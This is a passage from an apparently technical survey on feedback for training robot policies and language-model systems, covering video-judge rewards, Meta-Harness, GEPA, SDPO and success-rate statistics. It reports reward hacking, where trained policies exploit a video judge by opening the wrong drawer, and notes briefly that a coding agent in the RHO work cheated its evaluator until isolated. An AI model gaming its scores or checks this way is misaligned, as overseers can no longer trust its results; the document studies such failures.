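| Other failures | 68.7% | 0.18 | 1.43 | 47.3% |

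Attempts that move the right drawer and attempts that move the wrong one both become more common, while attempts that achieve nothing become rarer, much as in the experiment. The success rate can therefore rise even though the judge hardly distinguishes the two drawers. With stronger training pressure, only the highest scores matter. In a simplified version of the experiment, attempts that moved the wrong drawer got those scores, and the success rate fell.

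Luo and colleagues tested the explanation on a second task by predicting the results before training. The robot had to stack a bright red cube on a block, with another cube nearby as a decoy. The starting policy chose a cube mainly by its position, so stacking the decoy competed with stacking the target, and the relevant comparison was between the scores for these two outcomes. The researchers predicted that training on Robometer would increase wrong stacks in one arrangement of the cubes but not in two others. Wrong stacks rose from 20% to 69% in the first arrangement and fell from 18% to zero in both others. The evidence covers only two tasks, but these correct predictions support the explanation better than if it had only been fitted to results afterwards.

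### Checking and repairing the score

The same reasoning gives engineers a test to run before training. The engineer has the starting policy make a few hundred attempts, labels each as a success, a wrong-object failure or another failure, and scores them with the judge. If wrong-object failures score higher than the attempts they compete with, training will probably make those failures more common. Luo and colleagues needed between 120 and 512 attempts for this test, compared with 5,040 for one training run. On a real robot, a person can label that many videos by hand. But the test only covers failures that someone has thought to label.

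Some obvious fixes didn't work. One was to score each attempt again under the instruction for the wrong drawer and subtract that score, but attempts that opened the wrong drawer still ranked above successful ones. Cancelling the reward whenever another object moved also failed, because the robot often nudged the other drawers while opening the right one.

The repair that worked uses the simulator to copy the final state after each attempt, put every object that the instruction doesn't name back where it started, and render the pictures again for Robometer to score. A robot that opened only the wrong drawer now appears to have done nothing. Policies trained this way matched those trained on the simulator's own test, with 31.3% success and 16.0% wrong drawers. On the real arm, they opened the wrong drawer in 10.8% of trials, compared with 24.2% for ordinary Robometer training. The method needs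 a simulator during training, and it would also hide side effects from Robometer, such as a vase knocked over on the way to the right drawer.

*Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) examines another source of error, in which judges give the same attempt contradictory scores when the instruction is paraphrased. Memmel and colleagues included ten wordings of each instruction in their benchmark for this reason.

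Few independent tests measure how well judges hold up when policies are trained on their scores. *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of methods for checking robot policies, notes that claims of resistance to reward hacking usually come from a judge's own developers. It suggests scoring a trained policy with a panel of other judges, since a policy that has only learned to earn high scores from one judge should fail with the rest. This would catch faults peculiar to one judge, but a panel of Robometer and RoboReward would not have caught the wrong drawer, because RoboReward gave successes and wrong drawers the same average score, 0.95. Describe and Assess has a rule against substituting objects, which addresses this mistake, but nobody has yet published the drawer experiment with it as the judge.

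## Scores, summaries and full records compared in one experiment

A video judge reduces an attempt to a score because the training algorithm needs one. A coding agent that revises a program can read almost anything, so its designers have to decide whether to show it scores, summaries or the full record. Lee, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-Harness*, compared all three. Their tasks involve only text and software, with no robot or camera, so the results apply to physical systems only by analogy. (Yoonho Lee led this work. Other researchers named Lee led the work on RDA and RoboReward.)

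A *harness* is the program that surrounds a language model and determines what to store, what to look up and what to put in the model's prompt. Meta-Harness leaves the language model unchanged and has a coding agent, Claude Code with Opus 4.6, rewrite the harness. Each version has its own directory containing its source code, scores and *execution traces*, which record the prompts, tool calls, model outputs and changes to stored data. Before writing the next version, the agent can search all the directories with terminal commands such as grep, which finds lines containing a given piece of text.

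### Three feedback channels on one task

The comparison used text classification. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, had to predict criminal charges from case descriptions, diseases from symptoms, and the ingredients of a chemical reaction from its product. The model received labelled examples one at a time, and the harness selected which ones to include with each new case. The coding agent always had access to the source code and scores of earlier harnesses. The last column of the table gives the number of harnesses with which the model did better than it did with no examples.

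| Feedback to the coding agent | Median accuracy | Best accuracy | Better than no examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores | 34.6% | 41.3% | 26 |
| Scores and summaries | 34.9% | 38.7% | 23 |
| Scores and full traces | 50.0% | 56.7% | 39 |

With full traces, even the median harness beat the best one from either of the other searches. Adding summaries written by a language model to the scores brought no measurable improvement. Best accuracy fell from 41.3% to 38.7% with summaries, and Lee and colleagues suggest that summaries may hurt, but a drop of that size could easily be chance.

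In the same paper, when the agent wrote harnesses independently, without learning from earlier ones, the median was 34.0% and the best was 44.2%. The scores and summaries in the first two rows therefore seem to have helped no more than having no feedback. The search method may explain this as much as the scores do, because OpenEvolve, which evolves programs mainly from their scores, reached a median of 39.1%.

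All these accuracies come from the examples that guided the search. On held-out test examples, the harness that Lee and colleagues selected scored 48.6%, compared with 40.9% for the best hand-designed harness. They don't report test results for the searches with scores or summaries, or how much results vary between repeated searches. One lucky idea early in a search can raise the median, because later harnesses copy it. The 15-point gap is large, but the experiment needs to be repeated to confirm it.

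### How the agent found a harmful instruction

A summary's author has to choose what to keep before anyone knows which detail will matter. The search on TerminalBench-2, a set of 89 tasks that a model carries out by typing commands into a computer terminal, shows why this is difficult. The starting harness succeeded 64.4% of the time, and the agent's first three revisions went as follows:

1. It removed stray markers from the terminal output and added a way to break out of loops. It also wrote a new prompt that told the model to clean up after itself. Success fell to 58.9%.
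2. It changed how the model confirms that a task is finished, and kept the new prompt. Success fell to 57.8%.
3. It noticed that both failed versions shared the new prompt, and concluded that the cleanup instructions had made the model delete things it still needed. It restored the old prompt and kept the repairs from the first version. Success rose to 63.3%.

The agent would have seen the shared prompt under any of the three conditions, because it was in the source code. The traces could also show the commands the model used to delete its own work. A summary that described the intended repair and reported a lower score would probably have omitted those commands.

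The scores alone don't prove the diagnosis. All four percentages are consistent with a test of 90 trials. If there were 90 trials, the first two versions lost only five and six successes, which could be due to chance.

The agent found another fault in the traces before writing its fourth version. Some runs had essentially solved a web-server task and then spent 30 to 60 more steps checking it, because each check cancelled the model's statement that it had finished. A pass-or-fail score would record such a run as an ordinary failure. But fixing this fault also lowered the success rate.

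After six unsuccessful versions, the agent observed that all of them had changed the prompt, the finishing procedure or the processing of terminal output. It left those parts alone and added a list of the computer's installed languages, tools and files to the model's first prompt. This version was the best of the run. The long history showed the agent which kinds of change kept failing, which a trace of the latest failure alone could not have done.

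### Ten million tokens and how much of them the agent reads

One evaluation in Meta-Harness can generate up to ten million tokens, far more than a model can read at once. In the TerminalBench-2 search, the agent opened a median of 82 files before each revision. About 41% were source code, 40% were traces and 6% were score files. A search command can reduce a record that is too long to use to a few relevant lines, much as twenty lines of analysis code reduced the cup's sensor log to one sentence. Unlike a summary, a search lets the agent choose its question after it has seen the failure, and then ask another.

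Lee and colleagues estimate how much material earlier methods make available at each step, taking the largest task in each paper:

| Method | Material from earlier attempts | Tokens per step |
|---|---|---|
| OPRO | Solutions and their scores | 2,000 |
| GEPA | Written reflections on traces | 8,000 |
| AlphaEvolve | Programs and their scores | 22,000 |
| Meta-Harness | All code, scores and traces | 10,000,000 |

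OPRO shows a language model a list of earlier solutions with their scores and asks for a better one. Meta-Harness makes 5,000 times as much material available as OPRO and 1,250 times as much as GEPA, though its agent reads only part of it. The ablation doesn't test amounts this large, because it uses text classification, which produces the shortest records of the paper's three kinds of task.

### When a short written lesson is enough

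GEPA is the best argument against keeping everything. Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, improve the prompts of systems that call a language model several times, for instance to search for documents and then answer a question. Each revision takes four steps:

1. GEPA runs the system on a few tasks and records the model's inputs, reasoning and outputs.
2. An evaluation function returns a score and any text behind it, such as a compiler error or a list of unmet requirements.
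3. A language model reads this material, works out which instructions caused the successes and failures, and rewrites one prompt.
4. If the new prompt scores higher on the same tasks, GEPA adds it to a pool of candidates and tests it on a larger set.

The model that reflects on the failures receives traces, but only from a few recent attempts. Its conclusions from them carry over mainly as sentences in the next prompt.

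Agrawal and colleagues compared GEPA with GRPO, a widely used reinforcement-learning algorithm that changes a model's weights to raise its scores. They also tested MIPROv2, which relies mainly on scores to search for better prompts. The table shows averages over six text benchmarks with Qwen3 8B, a small open model.

| Method | Average score | Attempts per benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Original prompts | 45.2 | – |
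| MIPROv2 | 47.8 | – |
| GRPO | 48.9 | 24,000 |
| GEPA | 54.9 | 3,936 on average |

GEPA used most of its attempts only to test candidate prompts, and it needed between 79 and 737 training attempts to find its best prompts. GRPO scored higher on one benchmark, a set of 30 competition mathematics problems, with 38% to GEPA's 32%.

The comparison with GRPO changes two things at once, because GEPA learns from text instead of numbers and adjusts prompts instead of weights. MIPROv2 is a closer match because it doesn't change the weights either. GEPA beat it by 7.0 points with Qwen3 8B and 6.6 with GPT-4.1 Mini.

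Much of GEPA's gain still depended on how it used scores. It keeps every prompt that has the best score so far on at least one task, and chooses from these when it makes the next revision. When Agrawal and colleagues kept the same method of written reflection but always revised the prompt with the highest average score, the gain on four benchmarks fell from 12.4 points to 6.1.

GEPA's lessons are often short because they apply to almost every case. For example, one prompt tells the model to search for linked documents that the first search missed, instead of rephrasing the question. The fault in the TerminalBench-2 finishing procedure depended on the order of events over dozens of steps, which is harder to reduce to advice. On Meta-Harness's text-classification task, GEPA reached a median of only 32.6% and a best of 40.2%, but its developers designed it to improve prompts, not whole programs.

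### One coding agent and one set of terminal tasks

The case for full records depends on the agent being able to find the relevant information in them. Lee and colleagues tested only Claude Code, and they think the method became practical only with the coding agents of early 2026. A weaker agent might do better with a summary, just as CodeLlama's machine parts got worse when it received detailed measurements. *HERO* (2026) ran Meta-Harness with GPT-5 as the coding agent on four programming benchmarks, so the loop can run with another model, but *HERO* didn't repeat the comparison of feedback channels.

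A typical search evaluates about 60 harnesses and takes a few hours. Evaluations on a robot can't run that fast, and someone may have to reset the scene after every attempt.

On TerminalBench-2, Lee and colleagues used the same 89 tasks to improve the harness and to report its success rate, so the search could also have overfit those tasks. The improved harness scored 76.4%, compared with 74.7% for the hand-designed harness the search started from, a difference of less than two tasks. They checked the code for text copied from particular tasks, but that wouldn't catch a general-looking change that happens to suit these 89.

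The other tests are more reassuring. The text-classification harness averaged 73.1% on nine new datasets, against 70.2% for the best hand-designed harness. A harness that retrieves solved examples for mathematics problems raised five models' scores by an average of 4.7 points over no retrieval, but by only 1.3 points over ordinary keyword search.

### What a searchable record of a robot would contain

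For the robot arm with the cup, each attempt could have a directory with the program, the outcome, the sensor log, a list of contact events and a few camera frames from around each event. A line in that list might read "3.42 s, left finger loses contact, cup 14 cm above table". An agent could then search the lists from 20 attempts for lost contact above the table, open the matching frames and see whether the cup slipped or hit something.

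The event list is a summary, because somebody has to choose how much force counts as contact. A cup that slides slowly through the fingers might never trigger an event. The raw log has to stay in the directory so that the agent can recompute the events with another threshold. All the files also need a common clock, or the agent can't match a drop in force to a video frame. Lee and colleagues advise using machine-readable files with consistent names and a small program that lists the best versions and compares any two.

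*ACAP* (2026) describes a similar collection, with records of 162 attempts by real robots. The records contain instructions, programs, colour and depth images, measured robot states, commands and outcomes. Readers can use timestamps and identifiers to trace a command to the images it was based on and to the robot's response, and they can use an index to find attempts by task or robot.

Other systems already use such records to make improvements. In *ENPIRE* (2026), a coding agent logs trajectories, video and rewards from a real robot that inserts pins into holes, and inspects them before changing the training code. The agent in *RoboEvo²* (2026) receives a selection instead: camera frames, the point of failure and relevant notes from earlier tasks. *Self-Harness* (2026), a system for software agents, groups traces by recurring failure pattern before a model proposes changes.

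*EMHO* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) is the closest robotic counterpart to Meta-Harness, and it runs in simulation. It gives a coding agent every observation, plan, action and error message from past attempts, along with all earlier harnesses and their results. With a 27-billion-parameter model controlling the robot, success on held-out manipulation tasks rose from 26.4% to 39.4%. The second figure is optimistic because it is the best held-out result from any round of the search. The paper reports that the traces and the history of revisions each helped. One revision made a blocked robot abandon the rest of its plan and look for a detour. The agent could derive this rule from traces of robots repeatedly trying the same direction.

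Giving an agent this much access can also let it cheat. In *RHO*, Elmaaroufi, Svegliato and colleagues (2026) extended GEPA's approach to robot programs, using a coding agent that runs its own tests in the simulator and reads the errors. The agent cheated in early trials, so they isolated it from the evaluator. Without any feedback or new code during a trial, the final programs succeeded in 490 of 700 trials on the CaP-X tasks, about the same as CaP-Agent0's 478.

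Wei, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Scale and Selection*, tested how many records an agent needs. Their agent read the full trajectories of a simulated robot arm and revised its harness over 30 rounds. With 10 attempts per round, success reached 70% on the training cases but only 54% on held-out tasks, barely above the original harness's 51%. With 100 attempts per round, held-out success reached 67%. The larger batch gave the agent both more failures to study and more reliable success rates for choosing between versions, and the experiment can't separate these benefits. It also used ten times as many attempts, and Wei and colleagues cite a critique which found that gains from evolving harnesses often disappear when methods are given equal budgets and tested on held-out tasks.

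Even when the agent had 100 full trajectories to read, 22 of the 30 revisions it proposed scored no better than the version they were meant to replace. In a separate run, Wei and colleagues accepted every revision, and success on the training cases fell from 42% to 34% within eight rounds.

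## Training a model's weights on written feedback

Meta-Harness and GEPA change the program or prompt around a language model but not the model itself, so anything learned from past attempts has to go back into the model's input every time. Training stores it in the model's weights instead. But the usual training algorithms accept only scores, so they can't use written critiques directly.

### How a score changes the weights

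A language model writes an attempt one token at a time. Let *y*ₜ be the token at position *t*, and let *h*ₜ be the task plus all the tokens before that position. The model gives each possible next token a probability π(*y*ₜ | *h*ₜ). After an attempt, *policy-gradient* algorithms such as GRPO move the weights in this direction:

*A* × Σₜ ∇ log π(*y*ₜ | *h*ₜ)

The term ∇ log π(*y*ₜ | *h*ₜ) is the direction to change the weights in to make that token more likely. The *advantage*, *A*, measures how much better the attempt did than expected. The update makes every token in the attempt more likely if *A* is positive and less likely if it is negative. GRPO has the model make several attempts at the same task and uses each attempt's score minus the group's average as the advantage.

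The formula can use a number but not a sentence such as "the cup was still in the air when the fingers opened." When only the outcome has a score, all the tokens share one value of *A*, so the correct steps in a failed attempt are penalized as much as the mistake.

Suppose a model writes robot programs of four commands, each one token long. Three times it writes "find, grasp, carry, drop", and the cup falls over. The fourth time it writes "find, grasp, carry, place", which lowers the cup before letting go, and succeeds. The scores are 0, 0, 0 and 1, which average 0.25, so the advantage (the score minus the average) is −0.25 for each failed attempt and 0.75 for the successful one. "Find", "grasp" and "carry" each receive −0.25 three times and 0.75 once, for a total of 0. The total is −0.75 for "drop" and 0.75 for "place".

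The score therefore produces the right correction here, but only because one attempt succeeded and the programs were otherwise identical. Real programs differ in dozens of places unrelated to the failure, and the effects of those differences cancel out only over many attempts. If all four attempts had failed, every advantage would be zero and the model would learn nothing from them.

### A model that teaches itself

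Hindsight can supply a separate number for each token. Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, use the same model as both student and teacher, a method they call SDPO (Self-Distillation Policy Optimization). The student writes an attempt without any feedback. The teacher, which is the same model with the feedback *f* added to its input, then recalculates how likely each token of that attempt is. The credit for a token is

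*A*ₜ = log [π(*y*ₜ | *h*ₜ, *f*) / π(*y*ₜ | *h*ₜ)]

For one of the failed cup programs, with invented probabilities and the comment about the fingers as feedback, the two kinds of credit look like this:

| Command | Credit from the score | Probability without the comment | Probability with the comment | Credit from the comment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| find | −0.25 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 |
| grasp | −0.25 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0 |
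| carry | −0.25 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 |
| drop | −0.25 | 0.60 | 0.06 | −2.30 |

The teacher also has a probability for "place", which the student did not write. If the comment raises it from 0.30 to 0.90, "place" gets a credit of 1.10. SDPO uses these alternatives too, because its objective compares the complete predictions of student and teacher at every position:

minimise Σₜ KL(π(· | *h*ₜ) ‖ π(· | *h*ₜ, *f*))

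KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one probability distribution is from another. The teacher's predictions stay fixed during each step because training could otherwise close the gap by making the teacher ignore the feedback. Dong's chart-drawing method works similarly, but with a picture as the feedback.

In a published example, Qwen3-8B wrote a function to return all the numbers from 1 to *n* and received the feedback "Don't include n." The teacher's predictions changed mainly where the code sets the end of the range, although nobody had supplied a corrected version.

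Hübotter and colleagues tested SDPO on 131 programming-contest problems from LiveCodeBench. The model received error messages and failed tests as feedback, plus a correct solution if another of its attempts had produced one. SDPO reached 48.8% accuracy, compared with 41.2% for GRPO, and matched GRPO's final result with a quarter as many attempts.

Two ablations help explain the difference. One averaged SDPO's credits into a single number per attempt. This version still beat GRPO, but by less than SDPO with separate credits, so both the additional information and the finer credit seem to help. The other ablation varied the feedback. After 60 training steps, accuracy was 39.9% with error messages and test results alone, 42.6% with the model's own correct solutions alone, and 48.3% with both. Much of the information the teacher used therefore came from worked solutions rather than descriptions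 of the fault.

### Large gains on practised problems, none on new ones

Adhinarta, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* that this experiment trained and tested the model on the same problems. Training used half of each problem's test cases, and evaluation used all of them. Adhinarta, Wu and colleagues divided the problems into two sets, trained on one set for 200 steps, and repeated each run four times. The table gives the change in accuracy in percentage points.

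| Model | SDPO, practised problems with new test cases | SDPO, new problems | GRPO, new problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | +18.4 | −2.5 | +3.7 |
| Qwen3-14B | +17.2 | −0.5 | +4.9 |
| Olmo-3-7B | +16.7 | −9.9 | +2.6 |

SDPO led GRPO on the practised problems at 80 steps, the length of the original comparison, but with both Qwen models GRPO overtook it after about 160 steps. A likely reason for the poor results on new problems is that the teacher often sees a correct solution to the exact problem, so the student can match the teacher by memorising that solution. *DemoPSD* (2026) describes this as leakage, in which the student picks up cues that depend on information it won't have later.

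Adhinarta and colleagues also compared the direction of each method's updates with the direction that would raise the score on new problems. SDPO's updates varied little between runs, but they were less aligned with that direction than GRPO's, and for Qwen3-8B they pointed away from it. This test somewhat favours GRPO because the reference direction also came from GRPO, so the accuracy on new problems is stronger evidence.

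In a related method for mathematics, the teacher sees a reference solution. Adhinarta and colleagues replaced it with the solution to a different problem. In the setting closest to the original one, Qwen3-8B scored 65.1% after training with the mismatched solution, 65.0% with the right one and 65.3% with none. The untrained model scored 63.1%, so the gain evidently didn't come from the solution's content. Researchers could similarly test whether a model learned from critiques by shuffling them between attempts.

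Memorising a solution does no harm when the aim is to solve one particular problem. Hübotter and colleagues also applied SDPO separately to each of nine very hard problems. It found a solution within 2,750 attempts 53.2% of the time, compared with 41.5% for repeated sampling from the unchanged model and 35.6% for keeping the feedback in the prompt. A robotics team with a single task is in a similar position, although few teams could run 2,750 attempts on a real arm.

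### Learning from the corrected attempt

A critique can also improve training by producing a better attempt to learn from. In one of two methods from Song and colleagues, RLTF-SD, the model makes an attempt, receives a critique and writes a revision *y*₁. Training then makes the revision more likely as a response to the original task *x*₀, without the critique:

(*R*(*y*₁) − *b*) × ∇ log π(*y*₁ | *x*₀)

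Here *R* is the revision's score, and *b* is the average score of the first attempts. GRPO normally subtracts the average score of the revisions instead, but that can eliminate the training signal. If critiques help so much that 95% of revisions are correct, all the revisions in a group of eight will be correct about 66% of the time (0.95⁸), and each will then have an advantage of zero. If only a quarter of first attempts succeed, subtracting their average score, 0.25, gives every correct revision an advantage of 0.75.

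RLTF-SD gives every token in a revision the same credit, so it doesn't use the critique to locate the mistake during training. The critique has its effect earlier, by changing what the model writes in the revision.

The other method, RLTF-FM, trains the model to predict the critique as well as to score highly. It adds the term −log π(*c* | *x*, *y*) to the training loss, where *c* is the critique of attempt *y* at task *x*. Every attempt receives a critique, even when none succeeds. Song and colleagues calculate that with scores alone, a model that succeeds once in 1,000 attempts needs on the order of 1,000 attempts to reliably estimate even one component of the update.

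They trained Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, with critiques from Qwen3-235B. The table shows accuracy on first attempts, with no critique available:

| Task | Before training | GRPO | GRPO with critiques and revisions | RLTF-SD | RLTF-FM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves (logic) | 5.8% | 37.3% | 35.2% | 80.2% | 88.0% |
| Shortest Path | 3.4% | 38.5% | 38.4% | 83.0% | 90.5% |
| Binary Matrix | 0.1% | 12.5% | 95.0% | 97.6% | 97.8% |
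| MATH500 | 37.6% | 52.6% | 52.3% | 54.8% | 56.7% |

On three of the four tasks, critiques hardly improved the model's first attempts when it used them only to revise its answers during ordinary GRPO training. The new methods made a large difference on two of the puzzles and a small one on mathematics, where the test problems differed more from the training problems.

Song and colleagues also replaced each critique with a sentence stating only whether the answer was correct. RLTF-SD then did clearly worse, so its gains don't come just from having a second attempt. But a critic with about 30 times as many parameters as the learner may also know how to solve the problem, and its critiques can pass on some of that knowledge. A test with the learner as its own critic would show how much this knowledge contributes to the gains.

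### Learning which answers earn praise

Renjie Luo and colleagues train a model to reproduce each answer given the comment that the answer received. (A different Luo led the experiment with the wrong drawer.) Training maximises the average of log π(*y* | *x*, *c*) over recorded tasks *x*, answers *y* and comments *c*. Nobody has to mark a comment as good or bad. After training, a user puts praise in front of a new task, and the model writes the kind of answer that tends to receive that praise.

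Ideally, the trained model follows Bayes' rule, with π₀ as the original model and *p* as the critic's habits:

π(*y* | *x*, *c*) ∝ π₀(*y* | *x*) × *p*(*c* | *x*, *y*)

Suppose the original model gives careful answers 20% of the time and careless ones 80%. A critic writes "correct and clear" about 90% of the careful answers and 10% of the careless ones. Careful answers with that comment then make up about 18% of all answers, and careless answers with it make up about 8%. With "correct and clear" in its input, the trained model should therefore give a careful answer about 0.18/0.26, or 69%, of the time.

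In a later stage, the model generates new answers with praise included in its input. The critic comments on these answers, and training continues on each answer paired with the comment it actually received. If the critic criticizes an answer despite the praise in the input, that answer becomes an example of what earns criticism.

GPT-5-nano supplied both the comments for this method and the scores for GRPO, which makes the comparison between text and numbers unusually direct. The two performed about equally well, raising the average over five mathematics benchmarks from 27.0% to 38.7% with comments and 38.4% with scores. The method also relied on some numbers, because the researchers selected one correct and one incorrect answer per problem for the first stage and used scores to pick out the praise.

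The model learned what the comments meant. On one benchmark, its accuracy was 68.5% when the input contained praise and 17.1% when it contained harsh criticism. But when the praise included the word "concise", the model wrote shorter answers, received more comments about being concise, and shortened its answers again. This eventually made training unstable, so Luo and colleagues had to remove comments about length.

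### Weak readers and wrong comments

SDPO depends on a model that can work out from feedback where it went wrong. SDPO did better than GRPO with the larger Qwen models but worse with Qwen2.5-1.5B. Earlier work cited in *A Privileged Teacher That Only Scores Cannot Search* (2026) shows that finding a mistake can also take explicit reasoning, but SDPO's teacher recalculates probabilities without writing out any reasoning. Li, Nijkamp and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Language Feedback via Variational Policy Distillation*, therefore also train the teacher to make better use of critiques. They report better results than earlier self-distillation methods on science and programming tasks, but find that their method is limited in mathematics and with very weak starting models.

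Hübotter and colleagues acknowledge that SDPO may learn nothing from misleading feedback, but it could also learn the wrong lesson. If a video judge wrongly reported that the gripper had missed the cup, the teacher would greatly lower the probability of "grasp", which was correct, and only slightly lower that of "drop". A failing score would at least have lowered both equally. Vision-language models make such mistakes often enough for this to matter, as GPT-4 did when it answered questions about machine parts.

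Training on a better-informed teacher can also become unstable. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (Robert and Qader, 2026) reviews such methods for mathematics and identifies the main failure as a gradual narrowing of the ways the model can reason. In *From Self-Distillation to Self-Practice* (2026), the choices of agents that act over many turns instead became close to random within 40 training steps, and their reward fell to zero. Robot control also takes many steps, so the method could fail there in the same way.

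### Finding instructions that a robot responds to

Most of these tests use text or code. Robots increasingly run on *vision-language-action models* (VLAs), which turn camera images and a short instruction into motor commands. A VLA trained on instructions such as "put the bowl away" may not be able to use a paragraph about its last failure, and SDPO would then have no useful teacher.

Jeong, Swamy and Bajcsy (2026), in *Learning What to Say to Your VLA*, leave the VLA's weights alone and train a second model to choose its instructions. The training has three phases:

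1. A vision-language model describes what the robot is doing in each frame of 50 videos per task. The instruction-choosing model learns to produce such descriptions from the camera images, and these serve as instructions.
2. GPT-5.4 rewrites each sequence of instructions in 16 ways. The robot tries them, and the instruction-choosing model learns the sequence that raises the success rate most.
3. Another component learns to predict from the first image whether changing the instruction will help. If the prediction is too low, the robot keeps the original instruction.

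After the first phase alone, the success rate fell in new environments, even though the instructions were sensible descriptions of the task. Only trying them on the robot showed which wordings worked. In this system the model chooses the text, but the feedback is still a score, because the search receives only success or failure. Every instruction in a successful sequence becomes a training example, whether or not it contributed.

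Jeong and colleagues report that the full system raised the VLA's success in familiar settings by 24.7% in simulation and 65.0% on a real arm. With a different VLA, success at sorting cubes on the real arm rose from 12 to 23 out of 30 trials. In one run, a person took a green cube back out of the correct basket. The VLA alone then put it in the wrong basket, while the full system gave the instruction "Put the green block in the blue bin" and the robot recovered.

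Fine-tuning the VLA directly on 50 successful attempts per task did no better than this method with 10. The figure of 10 appears to leave out the attempts needed to try the 16 rewritten sequences, which would take a lot of time and effort on a real robot.

New instructions can also make a robot perform worse. Jeong and colleagues collected cases in which new instructions had lowered the success rate, and set the threshold in the third phase so that about 90% of those cases fell below it. The share of harmful cases in which the system still changed the instruction dropped from 38.9% to 9.3% in simulation and from 61.1% to 2.2% on the real arm. The guarantee of about 90% holds only for situations similar to those used to set the threshold.

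### Training a robot on coached successes

*CoachSI* (Tao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) changes the weights of a robot policy in a simulated kitchen. The policy could usually carry out single steps but often got stuck in the middle of a longer task. A vision-language model acted as coach and used the camera images to choose the next step from a prepared list, which then replaced the task instruction. The researchers kept the successful attempts, restored the original task instruction, and trained the policy on the result. This resembles RLTF-SD in that the text helps the policy succeed, and the policy then learns to repeat the success without it.

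The table shows success on 18 long tasks in kitchens that were not part of the training data collection.

| Policy | Success |
|---|---|
| Original | 47.4% |
| Original, with the coach present | 41.9% |
| Trained on more human demonstrations | 49.4% |
| Trained on its own successes | 51.9% |
| Trained on coached successes, coach sees images | 56.8% |
| Trained on coached successes, coach reads the simulator's state | 59.3% |

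All the policies were trained on the same amount of data. Success was only 51.7% when the coach's step-by-step instructions were left in the training data, so replacing them with the original instruction is essential. A second training run reduced the average lead over training on the policy's own successes from 7.3 to 5.5 points.

Coached attempts make good training data even though the coach lowers the success rate, because keeping only the successes removes most of the harm before training. With the coach present, the policy completed 28.7% of the attempts that it failed alone, but it failed many that it would otherwise have completed. Some of both changes would happen without the coach, because the policy doesn't succeed on the same attempts every time.

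A separate test started from 500 situations in which a policy was stuck. Naming the correct next step in the instruction made the policy 4.6 times as likely to complete that step. The reported gain was 10.5 percentage points, which implies a rise from about 3% to about 13%. Most of the stalls therefore continued, although Tao and colleagues call such stalls resolved. Naming the wrong step gave a lower success rate than leaving the instruction unchanged.

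*Training Generalist Navigation Policies via Action Self-Distillation* (2026) is closer to SDPO in form. Its teacher uses the path from a recorded drive to generate a goal and an explanation in words, which the student learns to produce along with the path. However, the feedback is the recorded path rather than a comment on a mistake. The coached policy and the instruction-choosing model learn only from attempts or wordings that worked, so they don't use written explanations of why an attempt failed either.

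## What a reported success rate leaves out

Tao and colleagues compared their coached kitchen policies by success rate, and most researchers who test robots controlled by language and vision models do the same. Unlike many training algorithms, people who read the results don't need a single number.

Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues (2024) write in *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* that success rate is the dominant measure in robot learning, especially in tests on physical robots. They add that papers often give little or no information about how many runs there were, how each run started or what counted as a success.

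People watching the same robot can disagree about whether it succeeded. Three researchers watched a robot pour ice from a cup into a sink, hesitate for a few seconds, and tip the cup over while putting it back on the table. Two called this a failure and the third called it a success. They recommend that the person who designs a behaviour write detailed success criteria in advance and that someone else do the scoring, since a second person is more likely to notice gaps in the criteria.

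### What 20 runs can establish

If a policy succeeds in 16 of 20 runs, as with the cup, its true success rate could still be well above or below 80%. The 95% *Wilson interval* contains every rate *p* that satisfies

|*p̂* − *p*| ≤ 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

where *p̂* is the observed rate and *n* is the number of runs. The square root is the standard error, the typical difference between the observed and true rates. At *p* = 0.58, the standard error for 20 runs is 0.11, and 1.96 times that is 0.22, exactly the distance from 0.58 to 0.80. The lower limit is therefore 58%, and the same calculation gives an upper limit of 92%.

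| Successes | Observed rate | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| 8 of 10 | 80% | 49–94% |
| 16 of 20 | 80% | 58–92% |
| 40 of 50 | 80% | 67–89% |
| 160 of 200 | 80% | 74–85% |

Suppose one policy has a true success rate of 80% and another has 70%, and a lab runs each 20 times. The worse policy will score higher about 18% of the time and tie about 11% of the time. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference with a 5% significance test, the lab would need about 290 runs of each policy.

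Few labs can run that many trials on a physical robot. As a result, many published rankings rest on differences smaller than their uncertainty. *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (Barreiros, Beaulieu and colleagues, 2025) warns of a significant risk that many robotics papers are measuring noise.

They also warn against treating two policies as equal because their intervals overlap. For example, if one policy succeeds in 30 of 50 runs and another in 40 of 50, their intervals are 46–72% and 67–89%, which overlap. Yet a standard test of the difference gives a *p*-value of about 0.03, fairly good evidence that the policy with 40 successes is better.

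The interval also assumes that every run has the same chance of success, but that chance can depend on how the run starts. Kress-Gazit and colleagues had two policies each fold a shirt five times from each of five starting arrangements. The policies succeeded 72% and 80% of the time. Both always succeeded from three of the arrangements and mostly failed from a fourth. Either policy could have looked much better than the other if it had been tested mainly from the easy arrangements and the other mainly from the hard ones.

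The first shirt-folding policy succeeded in 13 of 20 runs from four starting arrangements. After the lab was reorganised, it failed all eight new runs from the same arrangements. If nothing had changed, a split this uneven would occur only about once in 500 times. Because the researchers had recorded the arrangements, they could tell that something else in the lab had probably affected the policy.

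### Similar success rates with different faults

Kress-Gazit and colleagues compared two policies that put an energy bar on a wooden tray, and their comparison shows what a more detailed report can add. They tested each policy twice from ten starting positions, and the evaluator did not know which policy was running.

| | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Successes | 13 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| 95% interval | 43–82% | 48–85% |
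| Failures to grasp or hold the bar | 6 | 0 |
| Other failures | 1 | 6 |

The success rates give almost no basis for choosing between the policies. But when policy A failed, it was usually because it could not grasp the bar or dropped it too early. Policy B picked up the bar in all 20 runs, then sometimes moved away from the tray or put the bar somewhere else. Work on grasping would help A much more than B.

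If the policies were equally good at grasping, a split of six failures to none would occur about 2% of the time. So the same 40 runs give better evidence about the cause of failure than about the success rate. The 2% figure makes this evidence look somewhat stronger than it is, because the researchers could have chosen this comparison after seeing how the policies failed.

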